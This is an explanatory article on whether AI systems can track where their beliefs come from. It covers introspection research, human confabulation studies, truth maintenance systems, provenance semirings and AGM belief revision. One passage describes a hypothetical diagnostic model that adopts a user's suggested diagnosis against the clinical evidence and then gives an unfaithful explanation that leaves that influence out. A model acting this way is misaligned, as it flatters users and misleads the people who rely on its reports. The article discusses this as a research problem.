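# Could an AI system know where its beliefs come from, what supports them and whether they agree?

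## What would it mean for an AI system to know why it believes something?

An AI system knows why it believes something if it can correctly state where the belief came from, what supports it and what it conflicts with. Since the 1970s, researchers have built AI programs that keep a written record of their beliefs, with the source, support and conflicts of each, and can consult it while they work. We can call this record a ledger of beliefs. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, come without one. They readily give fluent answers to questions about their reasons, but those answers may have little to do with the process that produced the belief.

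A system believes a claim, as the term is used here, if it treats the claim as true across different questions and uses it in its reasoning. This definition leaves open whether the system is conscious.

### Four questions about one belief

Suppose an assistant that books medical appointments believes that the clinic opens on Monday. A ledger should contain the answers to four questions about this belief.

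- What exactly does the system believe? The clinic may open every Monday, or a new clinic may open its doors for the first time next Monday, and the two readings lead to different bookings.
- Where did the belief come from? It could be a page on the clinic's website, a remark by the user, some text from training, or an inference from the opening days of other clinics.
- What supports it now?
- What does it conflict with? The system may also hold that next Monday is a public holiday.

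An ordinary database could store answers to all four. The harder condition is that the entry must match what actually drives the system's behaviour. Suppose the entry gives the website as the source, but the assistant would have answered "Monday" whatever the website said, because most of the clinics in its training text open on Mondays. The entry then gives a good reason for the answer, but one that had no effect on it. An obvious check is to change the web page to "Tuesday" and ask again. If the answer is still Monday, the page probably did not affect it. Even this check can mislead when two reasons would each have been enough, because removing one of them leaves the answer unchanged.

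A belief's source and support are usually the same when the belief forms, which makes them easy to confuse, but they can differ later. Suppose the assistant reads "Monday" on the clinic's website, a receptionist confirms it by telephone, and the website then goes offline. The source is still the website, because the belief came from there, but the support is now the receptionist's word. If the clinic instead publishes a correction, the belief loses its support, but the assistant may still hold it because nothing linked it to the page.

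Confidence is a degree of belief, such as 90%, and does not show what the belief is based on. A system might be 90% confident in one belief because of a single official notice, and 90% confident in another because five web pages agree. If all five pages copied the same mistaken post, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems, but only a record of sources would show the copying.

Even identifying the source of a belief can take some judgement. *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance*, a psychological study, gives the example of someone who watches a weather report and concludes that it will rain tomorrow. That belief could come from seeing the map, from what the presenter said or from an inference that draws on both.

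### Where a language model keeps information

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Information that affects its answer can be in several places.

A model's weights are numbers, often many billions of them, learned in training and normally fixed once the model is in use. Its parametric knowledge is what it has stored in those weights. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer and word position while it processes a particular text, and they last only as long as that processing does. The prompt is the text the model is given, including the user's question, any accompanying documents and any notes from earlier sessions. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. The model reads this text as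 it writes it, so the text can shape the answer, but the activations need not follow the steps the text describes.

An AI system usually contains more than the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as a model plus a "harness", the code that builds the model's prompts, calls its tools and manages its state. A ledger could therefore be a file in the harness, which the code copies into the prompt when needed. Because of the way training works, it is harder to say whether anything like a ledger could exist inside the model.

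In training, the model tries to predict passages of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the errors smaller. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $x_1, \dots, x_B$ for a batch of passages and $\ell(x_i; \theta)$ for the model's error on one of them. In its simplest form, a training step is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla \ell(x_i; \theta)$$

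where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step, and the gradient $\nabla \ell$ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. Each passage contributes a slight push to a great many weights. The algorithm averages the pushes, applies the result and throws the separate contributions away. The next step then changes the same weights again, and those weights also serve grammar, chess and French cooking. Nowhere does the procedure write down which passage moved which weight, and there is no slot beside "the clinic opens on Monday" in which to put a web address. A till that shows only the running total has the same defect: the sum is right, and nobody can read off it who paid.

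A model can still learn a sentence such as "according to its website, the clinic opens on Monday" and repeat it. The attribution is learned content like any other, not a record of how the model learned the opening day, and the model may attach a likely website to something it learned elsewhere. Text in the prompt is easier to deal with because the document is still there and the system can point to it. But if the weights already favoured Monday, pointing to the document does not establish that it changed the answer.

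### Introspection and its imitations

Introspection is reporting on one's own internal states in a way that depends on those states. Scholars disagree about how much even people can introspect. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reports that some tie introspection closely to consciousness while others call it an elaborate illusion, and describes the first attempts to test for it in language models.

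The usual mark of introspection is privileged access, an advantage in reporting on oneself that an outside observer lacks. In *Introspective Interpretability*, the computer scientist Belinda Li says that a model has privileged access if it explains itself more accurately than a second model that has the same resources for training and running and can see the first model's inputs and outputs. Without the condition about resources, a model could qualify by trying many variants of a question on itself, noting how its answers change and reporting the pattern, even though a second model with the same resources could run the first one in the same way and learn as much.

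*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) requires that the facts a model reports depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. The paper argues that such privileged access is necessary for introspection in the strong sense but not sufficient. For example, a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes some threshold. The rule could be very reliable, and no reader of the prompt could match it, but nothing in it represents the system's states as states. Singh and colleagues call the missing ingredient second-order computation, meaning representations of other representations.

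A ledger probably needs less than knowledge in the strong sense. An entry that reliably tracks the cause of a belief is useful even if a crude mechanism wrote it. The threshold rule is too narrow, because it handles only one question that somebody thought of in advance, and a ledger would have to cover reasons that nobody anticipated.

A faithful explanation names the factors that actually caused the answer. Li's example is a model that diagnoses patients and tends to adopt whatever diagnosis the user suggests, even when the clinical evidence supports a different one. A faithful explanation from this model would mention the user's suggestion. A list of symptoms would sound better but would be unfaithful because it leaves out that influence.

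Confabulation is giving a plausible account of one's own reasons without drawing on those reasons. It differs from lying, because a liar knows the real reason and hides it. A confabulated account can still be correct, since someone who infers what would normally cause such an answer will often be right. An accurate explanation is therefore not by itself evidence of introspection. Psychologists ran into this problem in studies of people decades before it could be studied in language models.

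### How well people do

The classic evidence is in Nisbett and Wilson (1977), *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by a factor of almost four to one. Position had influenced their belief about which pair was best, but nobody gave it as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

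People also miss causes that they remember. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs, among them "ocean-moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such questions, learning the relevant pair raised the frequency of the target answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said instead that Tide is the best-known detergent, or that their mother uses it.

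In an experiment that Maier published in 1931 and Nisbett and Wilson retell, people credited a cause that had no effect. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. Once a participant was stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, the participant tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier had also found that a different hint, twirling a weight on a cord, helped nobody. Some participants saw this useless hint before the real one, and all of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had played any part.

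Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for their reasons judge which causes would plausibly produce a response of that kind, without looking inward. If so, an outsider with the same general knowledge should give the same reasons. Nisbett and Bellows tested this. Participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect such ratings.

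| Rating of the applicant | Participants' reports against true effects (correlation) | Participants' reports against observers' guesses (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy toward clients | .14 | .84 |
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

Participants identified the reasons for their intelligence ratings very accurately. Observers were just as accurate, at .98, since everybody knows what is supposed to bear on a judgement of intelligence. On the other ratings, both groups were inaccurate in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report should not count as awareness unless it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the situation. Li's comparison between two models follows the same logic.

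These studies have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson state themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to go wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some participants may have denied a cause to avoid looking foolish, and others may have been right that something else mattered more. The correlations in the table also compare group averages, so they cannot show whether a particular person knew something specific about her own case. Other psychologists resisted the general conclusion. Ericsson and Simon, whom *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes as the opposing side, argued in 1984 that verbal reports are a rich source of data on thinking. Nisbett and Wilson allow that people have direct knowledge of what they feel, intend and attend to. They doubt that people have such knowledge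 of the process that leads from a cause to a judgement, which is the part a ledger has to record.

Feeling sure about what caused a belief doesn't show that the explanation is right either. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people feel certain of a cause when the possible causes are few, conspicuous and plausible, and when they have seen the cause and effect occur together before. All of these conditions can hold even when the supposed cause had no effect.

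People can even be unaware that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 study in which Goethals and Reckman recorded high school students' opinions on busing, the transport of children between districts to integrate schools by race. A week or two later, the students discussed it in small groups, each including a well-prepared confederate who argued against the view the others shared. Most of the students who had favoured busing then opposed it. The experimenters asked them to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. On average, the students remembered having opposed busing all along. Students who had not joined a discussion recalled their original opinions accurately.

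Source monitoring is the process by which people judge where a memory came from. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out the main theory of it in 1993. Johnson and Mitchell explain in *Source Monitoring* that a memory typically has no label giving its origin, so people infer the origin from the memory's features, usually fast and without deliberation but sometimes by slower reasoning. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of a news story remembered with sounds but no pictures, which probably came from the radio. People also draw on general knowledge, so they can judge a source by plausibility alone. *Source memory for advertisements* describes people deciding that they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics.

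People can remember a fact after completely forgetting where they learned it. In *Source Memory*, Schacter, Osowiecki and colleagues (1994) played participants 32 invented facts about celebrities, such as that Bob Hope's father was a fireman. Each fact came from a different speaker, whose photograph appeared on the screen. In the condition where participants rated how believable each fact was, older adults recalled 90% of the facts ten minutes later and younger adults 93%. When asked for the speaker's sex, race and age group, the younger adults got all three right for 47% of the facts and the older adults for 15%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Because both groups scored so close to the maximum on the facts, the test could have missed a real difference in memory between them, so Schacter and colleagues ran a harder version in which both groups recalled less than 80% of the facts.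 The older adults still identified sources at chance level, but the younger adults reached only 19%, so the task was hard for both groups.

The resemblance to a language model is suggestive but limited. In both cases, the content is retained without a record of its source, and a plausible source is easy to make up. But people often remember something about the occasion, such as a voice or a room, that helps them work out the source. It is not clear that a model's weights keep anything comparable.

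### What such access would be good for

The most direct use of a record of what supports each belief is to correct an error and its consequences. Suppose an assistant believes that a clinic opens on Monday, and has made a booking, set a reminder and planned a bus route on that basis. If the user says the clinic opens on Tuesday, the assistant can correct that one answer and still leave the booking, reminder and route unchanged. With the record, it could find everything that depended on the mistake.

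A record of sources also helps when a source turns out to be bad. If the website that supplied the opening day proves to be a fake, the assistant should give up the beliefs that rest only on that site and keep those with independent support. Someone who remembers the facts but not who stated them, like the older adults in Schacter's experiment, cannot do this when one of the speakers is exposed as a liar.

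Auditors also have an interest. A hospital that uses a diagnostic model would want to know whether the model's conclusions rest on symptoms, the patient's sex or a hint from the doctor. Li adds that a user could ask a model with faithful self-descriptions to stop using gender and expect its behaviour to change, and that such a model might catch its own unsupported claims before anyone sees them. Li presents these as hopes for a young research programme.

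These uses all depend on the entry naming the real cause, and a wrong entry can do more damage than a blank one. If the ledger lists the website as the reason for "Monday" but the belief actually comes from the weights, an operator who deletes the website from the system's records will think the problem is solved, while the assistant keeps booking patients for Monday.

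## How would a ledger of beliefs work?

Computer scientists built working ledgers of beliefs in the 1970s and 1980s and called them truth maintenance systems. Such a program stores which beliefs rest on which others, and when something changes, it works out what the system should still believe. Despite the name, it cannot check whether a belief is true. Jon Doyle's 1979 program is the classic example.

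*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) divides a reasoning system into two parts. The problem solver contains the knowledge of the subject, such as electronics or clinics, and draws inferences. The truth maintenance system records them. For each inference, the problem solver passes on a justification, which consists of the conclusion and the beliefs used to reach it. The truth maintenance system treats each belief as a symbol, without using its meaning. Suppose the problem solver infers that the Elm Street clinic has a nurse, because every clinic has a nurse and Elm Street is a clinic. The truth maintenance system records only that symbol 3 follows from symbols 1 and 2, and it would record a silly inference in the same way.

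### Doyle's system

Doyle's program labels each belief *in* if the system currently holds it and *out* if it does not. Both "the clinic opens on Monday" and "the clinic does not open on Monday" can be out, in which case the system has no belief either way.

A justification has two lists, one of beliefs that must be in and one of beliefs that must be out. It is valid when every belief is labelled as its list requires. The second list makes defaults possible, which are conclusions the system draws unless it has a reason not to. For example, an assistant can trust a website as long as it has no belief that the website is wrong.

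The appointment assistant believes that the clinic opens on Monday, which here means one date, 7 June. The clinic's website gives the date as "Monday, 7 June". A health directory lists 7 June without the weekday, and a calendar entry shows that 7 June is a Monday. The website is enough to support the belief by itself, but the directory and the calendar are enough only together. The symbols $w$, $r$ and $k$ stand for the beliefs that the website's notice, the directory's listing and the calendar entry, respectively, are right. The ledger contains six justifications.

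| Belief | Must be in | Must be out |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ | – | The notice is wrong |
| $r$ | – | The listing is wrong |
| $k$ | – | The calendar entry is wrong |
| The clinic opens on Monday | $w$ | – |
| The clinic opens on Monday | $r$, $k$ | – |
| The Monday bus route is the one to take | The clinic opens on Monday | – |

At the start, the system has no reason to think any of the three sources wrong, so $w$, $r$ and $k$ are all in, and both justifications for the opening day are valid. The program picks one of them, say the one based on the website, as the belief's current support.

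Suppose a user now reports that the website is a fake. The problem solver adds a justification for "the notice is wrong" with nothing on either list, which makes it valid whatever else the system believes. The relabelling goes like this:

1. "The notice is wrong" goes in.
2. That invalidates the only justification for $w$. The program clears the label of $w$ and of every belief whose current support runs through $w$, which here means the opening day and the bus route.
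3. The program finds no valid justification for $w$ and labels it out.
4. The justification that links the opening day to $w$ has failed, but $r$ and $k$ are still in, so the other one is valid. The opening day goes back in, with the directory and the calendar as its new support.
5. The bus route goes back in because the opening day is in.

The program never had to recheck the directory or the calendar. If there had been no directory, the program would have withdrawn both the opening day and the bus route, and no one would have needed to remember that the route depended on a web page.

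In a truth maintenance system, the recorded reason for a belief is the real one, because the program computes each label from the justifications alone. In Nisbett and Wilson's studies, people's explanations of their own judgements often lacked this property. However, it covers only what the problem solver passes to the system. De Kleer traces one family of faults to problem solvers that look up labels or justifications and use them to decide what to do next, without passing that dependency to the truth maintenance system. The record then omits a dependency that affects the system's behaviour.

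Circular support needs a separate rule. Suppose the directory and the website each took the date from the other. If the program labelled both in, each would have a valid justification, and the system would believe a date that nobody had announced. Doyle's program therefore requires well-founded support, meaning that the reasons for any belief that is in must trace back to something that needs no further belief, without passing through the original belief. Because the program clears the labels first, the directory and the website both start blank. Neither can go in until the other is in, so both end up out.

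Defaults can also create loops. Suppose the system believes that Dr Adams is on duty unless it believes that Dr Brown is, and the other way round. Two labellings satisfy the justifications, one with only Adams on duty and one with only Brown, and the program picks one of them. If a belief's only justification requires that same belief to be out, no labelling is acceptable. Labelling the belief in removes its justification, which forces it out and makes the justification valid again, so a program that doesn't check for this would flip the label forever. De Kleer lists the search for such loops among the parts of Doyle's method that take a lot of computation.

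### From a contradiction back to an assumption

A ledger must also handle conflicts between its beliefs. Suppose that, before anyone questions the website, the assistant calls the clinic and hears a recorded message saying that it is closed on 7 June. Let $v$ be the belief that the message is right, which the system holds unless it believes that the message is wrong. The problem solver marks "open on 7 June" and "closed on 7 June" as contradictory.

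Doyle's program now follows the current supports backwards from the contradiction until it reaches assumptions. An assumption, in this system, is a belief whose current support depends on some other belief being out. The program finds $w$ supporting "open" and $v$ supporting "closed". It picks one of them as the culprit, say $w$, and adds a justification for "the notice is wrong", resting on $v$. That puts $w$ out. Deleting $w$ would not work, because the default would bring it back.

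The contradiction is still there, because the opening day now rests on the directory and the calendar. A second trace leads back to $r$, $k$ and $v$. If the program picks $v$ this time, it adds a justification for "the message is wrong", resting on $r$ and $k$, and $v$ goes out. But "the notice is wrong" rested on $v$, so it goes out too, and $w$ comes back in. The assistant then accepts the website, the directory and the calendar, and rejects the message.

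If the program had picked $r$ in the second round instead, the assistant would have accepted the message and believed that the clinic was closed. The justifications show which assumptions cannot all be right, but not which one is wrong. Finding that out takes further knowledge, for instance that clinics often forget to update their recorded messages. As in this example, resolving one contradiction often produces another, and a belief may switch between in and out many times before the labels settle, which is why de Kleer calls the machinery cumbersome.

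The method, known as dependency-directed backtracking, takes much less work than always undoing the latest choice. De Kleer illustrates this with a puzzle in which three variables can each be 0 or 1, each value requires a slow calculation, and two conditions rule out some combinations. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 slow calculations. A program that always undoes its latest choice takes 14. Eight of those 14 are easy to avoid, because the program either changes a variable that had no part in the contradiction or repeats a calculation whose result it threw away.

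### De Kleer's version: which assumptions would be enough?

Doyle's program works with one labelling at a time. If the website and the recorded message disagree, it must drop one of them before it goes on, and it cannot easily compare the two possibilities. De Kleer encountered this limit with programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that each component works, predicts the voltages and compares them with measurements. When a prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions behind it must be false. The program chooses the next measurement by comparing predictions that contradict each other, so it needs to keep all of them available at once.

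De Kleer's assumption-based system therefore drops the single label "in" or "out". Each belief carries instead the sets of assumptions that would be enough to establish it. For the opening day, the label is

$$\{\{w\},\ \{r, k\}\}$$

De Kleer calls a set of assumptions an environment, and a set that leads to a contradiction a nogood. He requires every label to meet four conditions. No environment in the label may contain a nogood (consistency), and each environment must establish the belief (soundness). Every consistent environment that establishes the belief must either be in the label or contain one that is (completeness). No environment in the label may contain another (minimality), so the label above omits $\{w, r\}$ because $w$ alone is enough.

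When the problem solver reports a new justification, the program takes one environment from the label of each belief that the conclusion rests on and forms their union, repeating this for every combination. It then deletes any union that contains a nogood or another union. In an example from the paper, a conclusion rests on two beliefs, one with the label $\{\{A,B\},\{B,C,D\}\}$ and the other with $\{\{A,C\},\{D,E\}\}$, and $\{A,B,E\}$ is a nogood. The four unions are $\{A,B,C\}$, $\{A,B,D,E\}$, $\{A,B,C,D\}$ and $\{B,C,D,E\}$. The program deletes $\{A,B,D,E\}$ because it contains the nogood, and $\{A,B,C,D\}$ because it contains $\{A,B,C\}$. The other two form the conclusion's new label. If the label has changed, the program then updates every belief that rests on the conclusion.

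The recorded message is now easier to handle. "Open" has the label $\{\{w\},\{r,k\}\}$ and "closed" has $\{\{v\}\}$, so the contradiction between them yields two nogoods, $\{w,v\}$ and $\{r,k,v\}$. The program records both without choosing which assumption to reject. It can still work out what follows if the website is right and what follows if the message is right, but it never combines the two. In classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, which is one reason earlier systems removed contradictions at once. De Kleer replies that a system needs to remove only the conclusions that depend on both sides of a contradiction.

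When the website is withdrawn, the system checks whether the remaining assumptions, $\{r,k\}$, contain any environment in the label. They do, so it keeps its belief about the opening day. Labels also handle circular support. If two beliefs rest only on each other, both labels stay empty unless one belief gains an independent reason. The environment for that reason then passes round the loop, and updating stops when it returns to the first belief, because it adds nothing new to that belief's label.

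The price is the number of possible environments. Each assumption can be in an environment or left out of it, which gives two options for the first assumption, two for the next and so on. With $n$ assumptions there are

$$2 \times 2 \times \dots \times 2 = 2^n$$

environments. The three assumptions $w$, $r$ and $k$ give eight, and the clinic opens on Monday in five of them: $\{w\}$, $\{w,r\}$, $\{w,k\}$, $\{r,k\}$ and $\{w,r,k\}$. The minimal label covers all five with two entries. With 1,000 assumptions there are $2^{1000}$ environments, a number with more than 300 digits. De Kleer considers the system practical even at that size, because it never lists the environments, and forcing it to consider every one takes a contrived problem.

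Minimal labels can still become very long in ordinary cases. Suppose a plan depends on ten facts and each fact has two independent sources, making 20 assumptions. A minimal environment for the plan picks one source for each fact, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ minimal environments. With twenty facts, there would be more than a million. Better evidence makes the label even longer, because each extra independent source for a fact multiplies the number of environments.

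### Reasons as algebra

Database researchers developed much the same structure while working on a different problem. A database answers a query by combining rows from its tables, and users often want to know which rows an answer came from. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) give each input row a symbol, and the database calculates with these symbols as it processes the data. It adds two rows' symbols when either row is enough to produce the answer, and multiplies them when the answer needs both.

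Written this way, the support for the clinic's opening day is

$$w + r \cdot k$$

Plus means alternative support and times means joint support. These operations need a commutative semiring, which is a set with an addition and a multiplication in which order and grouping do not matter, multiplication distributes over addition, adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. Green and colleagues prove that the usual rules for rearranging a query, such as the rule that a database can join its tables in any order without changing the result, hold for rows with symbols attached exactly when the symbols form such a semiring. A semiring has no subtraction, and the theory leaves out queries for rows that are absent, so it has no counterpart to Doyle's list of beliefs that must be out.

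To withdraw the website, set $w$ to 0:

$$0 + r \cdot k = r \cdot k$$

Something remains, so the belief survives. Now suppose that whoever compiled the directory simply copied the date from the clinic's website. The listing is then no better than the website, and $w$ takes the place of $r$:

$$w + w \cdot k$$

Setting $w$ to 0 now gives $0 + 0 \cdot k = 0$, so the assistant drops its belief about the opening day. The belief's two apparent supports were only one, because both depended on $w$. The calendar entry is still accurate, but the assistant can't use it without a date to look up.

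A list of contributing sources would not have shown this. The list for the original formula is $w$, $r$ and $k$, and it would be the same if the belief needed all three at once, in which case losing the website would leave the belief unsupported. Green and colleagues give a similar example, in which a database produces two answers from input rows $a$ and $b$. The first answer has the formula $2a^2 + ab$ and the second has $2b^2 + ab$, so both have the same list of contributing rows. But the database can produce the first from $a$ alone, in two ways that each use the row twice, and the second from $b$ alone. If $a$ turns out to be untrustworthy, the second answer still has support from $b$, but the first has none.

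The formula has a further advantage. Green and colleagues prove that a database can work it out once, with symbols, and substitute values later to answer different kinds of question. For the clinic:

| Question | Independent listing, $w + r \cdot k$ | Copied listing, $w + w \cdot k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Does the belief survive without the website? | Yes | No |
| How many ways are there to derive it? | 2 | 2 |
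| How likely is it that some support holds, if each independent source is right with probability 0.8? | 0.928 | 0.8 |

For the bottom row, plus means "at least one event happens" and times means "both happen". The directory and the calendar are both right with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, so if the two supports are independent, the chance that neither holds is $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$. With the copied listing, the second support can hold only when the first does, so it adds nothing. An assistant that treated the supports as independent would be too confident. Counting derivations would not reveal the mistake, because there are two either way.

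De Kleer's labels give the same result. With the copied listing, the environments for the opening day are $\{w\}$ and $\{w,k\}$, and minimality removes the larger one. The remaining label, $\{\{w\}\}$, has no trace of the directory, whereas the formula still shows that a second derivation existed. In Doyle's system, the justification for $r$ would now list $w$ among the beliefs that must be in. When $w$ goes out, so does $r$, and then the opening day and the bus route. For justifications without an "out" list, the three methods agree on what survives a withdrawal. Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *AutoResearch* on a ledger of research claims. Programs in the style of Doyle and of de Kleer both identified exactly the affected items in all 3,600 synthetic revisions.

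The methods also share a weakness. The formula changes from $w + r \cdot k$ to $w + w \cdot k$ only if somebody discovers and records the copying. Otherwise the ledger still shows two supports, and when the website proves to be a fake, the assistant keeps its belief because of a copy of the fake. Kumar and colleagues describe the general problem. A spurious support acts as an alternative path that preserves an invalid claim, and a ledger cannot infer a dependency that nobody recorded. Even *PACMI* (2026), a recent attempt by Wang, Liu and colleagues to apply truth maintenance to the memory of language model agents, relies in its tests on human annotations for the links between existing memories.

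### Changing beliefs without storing reasons

Another school of thought does without recorded reasons. Its founding paper is *On the logic of theory change*, by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), and the theory is known by their initials, AGM. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied a similar problem in legal codes. When a legislature repeals a rule that also follows from other rules, it has to decide which of those to repeal as well.

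AGM represents what someone believes as a set of sentences $K$ that contains everything that follows logically from it. In AGM, anyone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* also believes that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it. Nobody actually holds every belief that follows from their others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* cites the philosopher Isaac Levi's reading of $K$ as the sentences a person is committed to, which are more than the person has in mind.

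$K$ can change in three ways. Expansion adds a sentence and its consequences. Contraction removes a sentence. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever contradicts it. Contraction is the difficult one, because a sentence that follows from others can be derived again unless some of those are removed too.

Suppose for simplicity that the assistant has just two beliefs, $w$ (the website is right) and $w \rightarrow m$ (if the website is right, the clinic opens on Monday). It wants to stop believing $m$. There are two largest subsets that do not imply $m$, namely $\{w\}$ and $\{w \rightarrow m\}$. AGM calls such subsets remainders. A selection function $\gamma$ picks the remainders most worth keeping, and the result of the contraction is whatever the chosen ones have in common:

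$$K \div m = \bigcap \gamma(K \perp m)$$

Here $K \perp m$ is the collection of all remainders. Alchourrón and colleagues call this partial meet contraction. If $\gamma$ selects only $\{w\}$, the assistant still trusts the website but no longer thinks that this settles the opening day. If $\gamma$ selects both remainders, the assistant keeps neither belief, because the remainders have nothing in common. The theory applies the same construction to the full, logically closed set.

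A reasonable contraction must satisfy six postulates. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list, the result must be logically closed (Closure), must not contain the removed sentence unless that sentence is a logical truth (Success), must contain nothing new (Inclusion), must equal the original set if the sentence was not in it (Vacuity), and must be the same for logically equivalent sentences (Extensionality). The sixth postulate, Recovery, is meant to keep losses small and requires that removing a sentence and then adding it back restores every original belief. Alchourrón and colleagues prove, in a representation theorem, that the operations satisfying all six postulates are exactly the partial meet contractions.

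Revision then takes two steps. To revise $K$ by a new sentence $p$, remove its negation and add $p$:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

The selection function depends on judgement. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, so that we give up a single observation before a law of nature, which explains a great deal. The ranking determines which beliefs to give up, and it need not include where any of them came from.

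### Where the answers differ

Truth maintenance follows what *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) calls the foundations approach, in which an agent holds a belief if and only if it has a satisfactory reason for it. AGM follows the rival coherence approach, which requires only that the new set of beliefs be consistent and as close as possible to the old one. In many everyday cases the two approaches give the same result.

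The two approaches can give different results when a belief loses its only reason. Suppose the website is the assistant's sole evidence for the opening day, and the assistant stops trusting it. Doyle's system immediately marks the opening day as out. In AGM, the assistant contracts by $w$, but since $m$ does not imply $w$, the six postulates do not require it to give up $m$. Depending on the selection function, it may still believe in the Monday opening with no evidence left for it. This seems the wrong policy for an assistant that books patients in, though someone who values minimal change might defend it because losing the evidence for a claim does not make the claim false.

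Doyle's program and AGM revision also handle new information differently. Doyle's program treats the newest belief like any other, so it could end up rejecting the recorded message in the example. AGM revision always accepts the new sentence, so the assistant would have to conclude that the clinic is closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this requirement to accept new information the most controversial of the postulates for revision, and describes later variants that weigh new information against old.

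Recovery causes the strangest results. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend then points out that the book is a historical novel, and the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Recovery now requires the reader to believe in both the son and the daughter again. The belief in the son can return only if the contracted set, the beliefs left after the reader gave up the children, still contains "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", and the same holds for the daughter. The reader therefore keeps two conditionals whose only source was the novel. A ledger of reasons gives the sensible answer because it records that the beliefs in the son and the daughter both depend on the book. Both are dropped when the book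 is discredited, and the new source supports only the belief that Cleopatra had a child.

Severe withdrawal is a form of contraction that does without Recovery, but it makes unrelated beliefs interfere with each other. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then for at least one of these beliefs, giving it up would mean giving up the other too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the search for a plausible contraction without Recovery, for logically closed sets, as still open.

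A common compromise is to work with a belief base, a set of sentences that a person holds in their own right, and to treat all other beliefs as derived. Derived beliefs disappear when their support does, much as in a truth maintenance system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob derives the second from the first and his belief that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

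AGM can reproduce this outcome by giving Abe and Bob different selection functions, one that protects the belief about Ms Smith's vote and one that protects the link between her vote and the party's position. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* proves that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. With suitable preferences, a system that stores no reasons can change its beliefs in the same way as one that stores them. But the selection function can't explain why Abe expects Ms Smith to vote for the subsidy, because it determines which beliefs he would give up first and doesn't record the newspaper article or conversation that convinced him.

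## Can a reasoner keep all its reasons and check that its beliefs agree?

A machine can store far more of its reasons than a person can, but it cannot in general check that all its beliefs agree. The number of combinations to check grows too fast as beliefs are added, and for some kinds of statement no method works in every case. A reasoner that tries to show its own reasoning is reliable faces further limits.

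### Is it worth storing reasons?

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people should not try to keep track of why they believe things. As Feldman (1989) explains in a review of the book, Harman thinks people mostly cannot remember their original justifications, and trying to would clutter their minds with information they don't need. The foundations approach, which allows no belief without a satisfactory reason, would therefore require them to give up most of their beliefs, which Harman finds absurd. He would let people keep a belief until they positively believe their reasons for it were bad.

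Doyle quotes Gärdenfors, one of the founders of AGM, as saying that the burden of tracking sources far outweighs the benefits, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. If a belief has caused no trouble, Gärdenfors sees little reason to abandon it when its original justification disappears.

Doyle replies that a theory of belief revision need not describe how people reason, since people might prefer a program that reasons differently if it does better. He also shows that a truth maintenance system can follow Harman's rule. The system gives each belief a justification with an empty "must be in" list and "this belief has been directly challenged" on the "must be out" list, so the belief stays until someone challenges it. A system that records reasons also need not act on them every time. In 1990 Doyle and Wellman proposed that a planning program should revise part of a large plan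 only when the expected benefit justifies the work.

Doyle points out that Gärdenfors never compared the computing time the two approaches need. When no justification has an "out" list, the time to update a truth maintenance system grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs, and usually much more slowly. With "out" lists, it can grow exponentially. But revision by AGM's ranking of beliefs can also take exponential time, even if the ranking never changes, and a ranking meant to reflect the system's reasons has to change whenever those reasons change.

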